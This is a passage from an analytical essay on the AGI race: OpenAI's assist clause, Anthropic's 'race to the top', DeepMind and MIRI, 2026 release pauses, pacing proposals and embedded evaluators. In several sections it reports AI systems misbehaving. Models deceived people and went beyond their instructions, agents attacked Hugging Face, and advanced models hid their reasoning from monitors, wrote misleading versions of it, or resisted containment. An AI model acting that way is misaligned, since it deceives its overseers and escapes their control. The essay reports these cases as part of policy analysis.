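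So the other project must have the right values, care about safety, be close to AGI and be ahead of OpenAI. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not define the other conditions or name anyone to judge them. It also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The better OpenAI does at this, the less often another project will be ahead of it.

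If OpenAI were second and kept the promise, the leader's lead would grow, as in the fourth row of the table. The promise could also calm a race before anyone invokes it, because a careful rival that believes OpenAI will step aside has less reason to cut corners. But the promise does not apply when the leader is careless, which is the case Legg worried about most, so OpenAI would then go on competing.

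The promise is still formally in place. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited it as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) required the new company to publish the Charter. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, lists the commitment among those that survived.

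In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that does not mention the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that the company will no longer step aside. The evidence doesn't establish that, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In the new statement, Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. This is a weaker commitment than the promise, because OpenAI could collaborate on safety and still compete. By September it was doing both, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

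OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in 2023, but this was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, and the idea did not get very far. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises a blog post arguing that Anthropic already qualifies under the clause and that OpenAI should concede the race to it.

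The wording gives OpenAI several ways to disagree. The company can point to its own models and deny that Anthropic is ahead, or deny that anyone is close enough to AGI. It can also deny that Anthropic shares its values, which is easy given the deep schism between the two companies that Murgia (2026) describes in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*

OpenAI might also think stepping aside would be wrong. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If all the leading companies assisted one project, that project would be much more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether this is better than a race depends on how far people can trust the project's owners, and therefore on the meaning of "value-aligned", which is undefined.

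The people who would have to invoke the clause also have a conflict of interest. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. Most of the directors who could tell OpenAI to stop competing therefore also answer to investors who would lose money if it stopped. One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September.

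Competition law could be another obstacle, since it generally restricts agreements between rivals not to compete. AI companies have asked for an exemption so they can cooperate on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

### The race to the top

Anthropic tries to make every company's AI safer, so its strategy doesn't depend on predicting which company will build AGI first. Amodei calls this strategy the "race to the top". His November 2026 essay describes three ways a careful company can influence its competitors. Competitors can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its responsible practices to attract the same employees. Its detailed risk reports also help the public oversee the whole industry. He believes Anthropic can use these methods to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't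 exist.

Amodei gives an example from hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to lower their standards, but he considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract this.

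He denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". That plan would fail if Anthropic came second or its AI turned out to be unsafe. A race to the top can succeed even if another company builds the first AGI, as long as that company has adopted good enough precautions. In the last row of the table, the leader can use a slow method because its rival uses it too.

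The evidence for this influence comes mostly from Amodei's own account. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI announced its own two months later, which is consistent with the strategy working. But the White House had also recommended similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI was under pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but worries that it could mislead competitors. An applicant who wants to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice without caring about it, and a competitor would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Competitors are also more likely to copy precautions that recruits can see than expensive ones that are hard to observe.

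Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it has also made many mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes sacrifices its own interests to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

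Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages its competitors to join both races. He thinks this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, because everyone then reaches dangerous systems sooner with protection that doesn't work.

Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 60%, a number invented for illustration, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year until somebody launches an AGI.

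| | Years until AGI | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company like Anthropic | 5 | 10% | 35% |
| Such a company, in the lead | 3 | 15% | 37% |
| Such a company, in second place | 4.5 | 13% | 32% |

In this example, the leading company makes everyone's safety work 50% more productive, but it also brings AGI forward by two years, and the risk rises slightly. If it brought AGI forward by only one year, the risk would fall to 31%, the lowest of all. Nobody has measured how much a leading company improves safety work or speeds up AGI, so Amodei's claim that his company's record validates the strategy is hard to check.

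The last row illustrates another of Mowshowitz's points, that a company can pursue a race to the top from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei agrees that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. The case for being in front depends on how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind, compared with how much doing so would slow the field.

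Amodei also has a reason for speed that does not depend on influencing competitors. He writes in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he does want democracies to win a race against those states. Setting an example for other American companies does not win that race. A Chinese developer that hires from a different pool of researchers also has less reason to care what Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down.

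## What safety-minded organisations did and what came of it

People on both sides of the 2008 argument later acted on their views. Legg and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010, and other people who worried about AI founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. All three companies set out to build AGI. MIRI followed Yudkowsky's approach and tried to solve the safety problem before anyone built AGI.

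### DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman a year later. Their mission, according to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg, was to develop AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. This is a reason to want AGI, but it doesn't concern rivals. Legg also made a point of discussing the dangers with job applicants, and he led the company's AGI safety team.

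MIRI played a small part in DeepMind's start. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference that MIRI ran under its old name.

At DeepMind, Legg still thought safety work should focus on real designs. In 2023 he estimated a 70% chance that researchers would solve alignment by 2028. He thought they had already dealt with many early worries, such as getting an AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account. But he also told TIME that the company was aligning Gemini, its largest model, with much the same techniques as other developers, and that he expected to need more interesting ones a generation or two later.

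By then a rival, OpenAI, had moved ahead. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than five months later Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis took charge of Gemini, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin came out of retirement to help. Legg was responsible for safety at a leading project, the position his 2008 argument called for. But when the race sped up, his project joined in, with precautions he described as ordinary.

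### OpenAI

In May 2015, Sam Altman gave a reason for starting OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, whose founders also took the danger of AI seriously.

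The public announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), was more diplomatic. It described a nonprofit free of the need to make money. The founders wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. By this argument, OpenAI could serve its purpose only if it was among the leaders.

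When Anthropic took the lead after late 2025, OpenAI did not act on its promise to stop competing and assist. It released GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck speed".

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In his November 2026 essay, he recalls wondering years earlier whether to work on AI at all. He decided he should because careful builders could lower the risk, especially when many actors can build powerful AI. Legg had started from the same premise, that others would build AGI whatever one careful team did.

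Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Anthropic began offering Claude to customers on the grounds that it was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. By waiting, Anthropic avoided setting off the race to sell chatbots, but it delayed that race by months at most.

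Anthropic later became less reluctant to lead. The LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei telling a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than those of other organisations. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed it was better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which confused forum members who remembered such remarks. Releasing a model slightly better than a rival's year-old one is compatible with not building much bigger models, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's caution in 2022.

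### MIRI's attempt to solve the problem first

In 2013 Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's plans with several sceptics, including Amodei. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". He wanted to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems standing in the way of a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. He didn't think MIRI had to build the AGI itself, as long as whoever did was concerned enough about safety.

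Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested a compromise between this view and Legg's. He argued that the more technical safety work researchers have done, the later a developer can add it to a design. Building safety in from the beginning requires the least technical work, but persuading a developer to do so takes much more outreach.

Amodei doubted that an AI became dangerous just because nobody could understand some of its parts. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system into a Friendly AI if Google built one as good as a human's. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to use one that only reported what it saw. He worried about parts that choose actions or change the AI's own code, since an error there could permanently alter its goals. He thought that if a team produced those parts by trial and error, researchers might need another 50 years to get anything useful out of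 the result.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. The industry has since largely taken that route. Developers use trial and error to train the same networks that choose an agent's actions, which is close to the case that worried Yudkowsky.

MIRI's researchers spent the following years on mathematical questions, such as how an AI can trust a successor cleverer than itself and how to design an AI that lets people correct it. In 2017 they also began a new line of research that they mostly kept private. MIRI reported limited progress on this research in its December 2020 strategy update, and its research leaders began looking for other approaches.

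In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans its first priority, followed by explaining the danger to the public and then technical research.

MIRI tried harder than any other organisation to follow Yudkowsky's advice to ignore rivals. It has since given up hope that anybody could solve the whole safety problem before somebody else built an AGI, and it now thinks the advice will not work unless governments first stop the race. It still considers partial safety inadequate, so it did not conclude that Legg had been right.

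This is fairly strong evidence against relying on one small team to solve everything in advance, but weaker evidence about how hard alignment is, because MIRI employed few researchers and chose unusual methods. A larger effort using different methods might have got further.

### Holding models back in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the lower "High" level before releasing it. For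 a model at the Critical level, the company must also do this during development.

The extra monitoring in OpenAI's new precautions adds about 20% to the computing power the company needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI's supply of computers is fixed, about 83% as much computing power is left for research. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress depends on computing power to the power 0.45, progress would slow by about 8%, or one month in a year. A leader with a lead of several months could lose that month and still be ahead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that customers may also wait longer for new models.

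Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical, the highest level of danger in the company's policy. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards, so reaching the Critical level changed how the company released the model but hardly delayed the release.

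On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

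So alignment tests can stop a release at a leading company, even when its competitors are close. But OpenAI gave up little by cancelling this one. Its previous model was only weeks old, and a replacement arrived about a month after the cancelled release date. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers dislike a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, for *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), that many employees no longer believed the companies' stronger, unreleased models could be safely released. In some internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote down a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others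 wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

Worried sources may be more willing to talk anonymously than colleagues who aren't worried, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. The companies didn't dismiss the doubts. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

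Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had just gone public, so the decision was probably more expensive than OpenAI's.

Pausing releases protects the public from misuse, but research can continue, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research may even lengthen its lead. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

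### The dismissals at OpenAI

A safety researcher inside a leading company can influence its AGI only if the company tolerates disagreement. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

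OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

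Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show how serious the breach was. In November it invited METR to evaluate its models from inside the company, so it did not cut off the evaluator. But formal access works better if employees feel free to tell evaluators where to look, and judging by the researchers' letter, some may now hesitate to do so.

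### If a rival releases a dangerous model

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing its models if they reached a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate protections. It dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed a similar concern, that no single company could slow down without regulation.

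Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do useful safety research, so the world may end up less safe. Legg made a similar argument in 2008. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

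OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written policies that allow for careless rivals.

| Policy | If rivals do not take comparable precautions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its own safeguards for that kind of risk | It must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
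| Anthropic, July 2026 | It carries out its own plan but does not promise to meet the stricter standard it recommends for the industry | It commits to staying in line with that standard only when confident that other relevant developers are doing the same |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt all the measures in its framework | It presents the measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

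In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach, but Constantin reports that the company was rewriting it by August, so the conditions may change.

The difference between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for all developers is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic considers a model to have reached this level if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and the trend looks likely to continue. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about a factor of two, close to that threshold. At this level, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious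 security projects, complete logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the risks.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company. He still thinks withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than silently breaking it later. Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic held its new models back anyway. A company can therefore act more or less cautiously than its written policy suggests.

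Lowering safeguards because a rival has none makes more sense for some dangers than others. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives terrorists a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second unprotected model of the same ability might raise this only to 11%, since the terrorists already have the first. But if each company's AGI has an independent 10% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, a second one raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. In that case, a rival's lack of safeguards is a weak reason to lower one's own, unless the second AGI can protect people from the first.

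Policies that depend on what others do can also encourage restraint. A rival that wants to be careful has less to fear if it knows Anthropic will match its precautions. But under the same policies, one careless release could lead everyone to weaken their precautions. A company also has to find out what its rivals are really doing before it can apply such a policy.

### Did the careful companies help?

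Amodei believes that Anthropic, his company, has made AI safer than it would otherwise be. The best evidence for this is probably the spread of written safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, that 11 others followed, and that California, New York and the European Union built on such policies in their laws. Governments also contributed to the spread by persuading 16 companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul to promise to publish such policies. Anthropic itself has since dropped its promise to pause, which was the part that would have constrained a company most.

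Companies sometimes give up some competitive advantage for the sake of safety. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of its training progress to help the industry agree on shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

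The opposite view is that each careful company mainly added a competitor. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build it differently, so the field went from one leading project to three. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 0% to 33% if nobody knows how capable any team is, μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

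rahulxyz judges the companies by what they did after their warnings. Their chief executives signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and then developed it faster. In September 2026 they called for a slower pace and went on to release models that beat their own earlier results. The post concludes that people should ignore what the companies say about risk. This goes too far, because OpenAI cancelled a release on the day the post appeared and Anthropic paused its own two months later. But both companies had kept their place at the frontier before they held anything back.

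How much good a new company does depends on how the others react to it. Suppose the existing companies' AGIs would have a 50% chance of being safe, and a new company has a one in three chance of being first. If its arrival makes the others hurry and lowers their chance to 40%, its own AGI must be at least 70% likely to be safe to keep the overall chance of a safe first AGI at 50%. If its arrival raises their standards and their chance to 55%, its own AGI needs to be only 40% likely to be safe. On these numbers, the company's effect on its rivals matters more than a moderate advantage in its own safety.

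Nobody can measure that effect, because it depends on what would have happened without these companies. Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but had not released it to the public, so the race might have started later without OpenAI. Chinese developers, who have trained on the outputs of American models, might also have progressed more slowly. But many of the same researchers would have worked on AI somewhere else, perhaps for companies run by people who share LeCun's lack of concern. Safety researchers would also have had weaker models to study.

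Nobody has yet built a system able to cause the catastrophe that Legg and Yudkowsky feared, so its absence doesn't settle the matter either. In 2026 the companies held back products that they could replace or release later. None of them has had to decide whether to hold back an AGI when it believed that a careless rival was about to launch one.

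## Getting every team to slow down

The dilemma rests on the assumption that others will keep building whatever one team does. If most developers slowed down together, a careful team could gain time without losing its place. In the earlier example, a team that waited a year while its rivals kept going raised the chance of a good outcome (W) only from 14% to 18.5%, because its chance of being first fell from 60% to 30%. If everyone waited that year, the team's chance of being first would stay at 60% and W would rise to 32%.

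How long a slowdown has to last depends on how much unfinished safety work helps. On the threshold view, if the theory takes four years to finish, a slowdown of one or two years leaves W at 2%, while a four-year slowdown raises it to 56%. This helps explain why people who agree that the race is dangerous ask for slowdowns of such different lengths. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt with no fixed end, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two.

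### A worldwide halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the major powers agree to stop all work towards superintelligence and enforce the agreement everywhere. The halt has three main parts:

- **Chips.** Computers that could train or run more powerful AI go to sites that international inspectors monitor. The limit for unmonitored chips would be low, perhaps eight of the best AI chips of 2024.
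- **Research.** Countries ban the publication of more efficient ways to build AI.
- **Enforcement.** If diplomacy fails, the signatories must be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules, even in a country that never signed.

Chips are the easiest part to control because few companies can make them. But a limit on chips weakens as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations to train today and the treaty allows 10^24. If the computation needed to train it falls by a factor of three each year, developers can build it within the limit after about four years. At the faster rates MIRI estimated, it would take one to two years. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well, which is much harder to police because researchers can share an idea in a conversation.

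Enforcement is the most alarming part of the plan, but it also makes the plan less hopeless than the strategies requiring unanimity that Yudkowsky dismissed in 2008. A coalition strong enough to stop everyone else doesn't need their consent, but it must include the United States and China, because neither could safely bomb the other's data centres.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, so they have a better chance of solving alignment. That could take decades, and people would meanwhile go without the cures and other benefits of a safe AGI. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

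### The proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

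In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, so a person could sign without thinking it was already time to do so.

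The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg. In 2008 Legg had taken the other teams' speed as given and asked what one team could do about it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, signed but warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

In September, OpenAI's leaders became more outspoken about the need to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He published the essay three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI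 of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Amodei published his own plan the same month. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
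3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing frontier development more generally. He wanted these rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed exempting companies from liability for harm just because they had complied.

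Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, such as working with embedded evaluators. A speed limit would have to slow the research inside the company, and Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models does not do that by itself.

### "We slow if you slow"

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that much is at stake, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI. The table shows the choice for a company and its rival, using invented numbers that combine profit and safety. Each cell gives the company's result first and the rival's second.

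| | Rival slows | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 8, 8 | 2, 9 |
| This company carries on | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

This company and its rival would both rather slow down and get 8 each than carry on and get 4 each, but each does better by carrying on, no matter what the other does. If this company slows unconditionally, it makes matters worse in one respect, because its rival can then get 9 by carrying on but only 8 by slowing.

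Suppose the company instead promises to slow if its rival does, and each can see what the other is doing. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one of them slows. The rival now gets 8 by slowing and 4 by carrying on, so it should slow. If the rival refuses, the company loses little by having made the promise, since it would have got 4 in a race anyway.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause for a time, provided that others near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a prediction, which is weaker than a commitment, and it doesn't specify who counts as near the frontier. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, so a pause that depends on Meta may never happen. Even if five other developers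 were each independently 80% likely to agree, the chance that all five would agree is only 33%.

Two companies with identical promises can also wait for each other forever, so somebody has to propose a date and a way to measure compliance. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

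The promise works only if cheating can be detected. A company that secretly carries on gets 9 if nobody notices. If its rival notices and speeds up again, both get 4. With these numbers, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 20%. But if the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, secretly winning might be worth 20 instead of 9, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 75%. Detection also has to be quick, because a company caught after six months may keep the lead it gained. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies therefore want neutral, government-backed verification that holds all of them to the same rules at the same time.

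### What embedded evaluators can verify

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Outside testers usually see a finished model, but embedded evaluators can also see how the company trains it. They could confirm that the company ran the tests it promised, learn of incidents it would rather not announce, and notice if a supposedly paused training run was still going.

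A speed limit is harder to check, because someone has to measure the pace of progress. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had such a wide margin of error that METR could not have told whether Anthropic was obeying a law that capped progress at double the old pace. Counting chips would help less than it once did, since better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress. It might be easier to enforce a limit on a specific practice, such as how much computing power AI agents may use for research without human approval.

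Evaluators also can't certify that a model is safe if nobody has a reliable test. Anthropic's own staff had full access to Mythos 5 and did not foresee how badly it would behave. Evaluators inside one company also learn little about a rival that has not let evaluators in.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who sits beside its employees and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited until Enron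 collapsed in a fraud scandal.

Amodei's legislative principles partly address this problem, since evaluators required by law would not depend on a company's goodwill. The law would also have to specify who pays the evaluators and when they can take a job with a company they have inspected. Until such a law exists, a company can end its arrangement with evaluators when it becomes inconvenient, which is when rivals would most want to know what the evaluators had seen.

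### If an authoritarian state carries on

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the usual objection in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Curi and colleagues report that he thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Amodei had already told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

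Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep advancing at the Americans' old pace. If the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up in a year. At 80% of full speed, they catch up in two and a half years. Either way, slowing down gives the Americans six extra months, the same as their original lead. A country that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead unless its follower advances more slowly than in this example. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so China would have to slow down as well, or someone would have to slow it.

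Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would advance more slowly, so the same lead would last longer. By November Amodei thought America's advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agreed.

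Slower American progress may also slow China directly. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, and they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. But export controls make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that believes the United States is using a safety agreement to preserve its lead has less reason to sign or to admit inspectors.

### Tegmark's case against a race by democracies

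In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacks the idea that democracies should win the race, a strategy that Amodei and the RAND Corporation have called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Eventually its rivals would be better off accepting the bargain than competing.

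Tegmark replies that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He thinks this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If they had one, he argues, they would gain by sharing it, since even the loser of the race would prefer a rival's controlled AGI to an uncontrolled one.

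Tan's model shows that the danger of a shared disaster doesn't by itself stop a race. But with the prize and cost in Tan's example, launching isn't worthwhile if the AGI's chance of being safe is below 10%, even if the rival is certain to launch. Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest if governments come to share his view that nobody can control an AGI. It is much weaker against someone like Amodei, who thinks careful builders can make the risk very small.

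Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each country would set binding safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and allow any system that met them. AGI would have to wait until its makers could guarantee its safety numerically. He notes that a jet engine's failure rate is below 0.0001% an hour. He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, because they don't want their own companies to launch something uncontrollable. Once the United States and China had both done so, they would have reason to press other countries to follow.

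This plan needs less trust than a treaty, because each country protects itself from its own companies first. But nobody knows how to calculate such a failure rate for an AGI, so in practice the standard would be close to an indefinite halt. It is also unclear what counts as tool AI. The agents that attacked outside companies in 2026 were doing limited jobs for their owners, and their developers had expected to control them.

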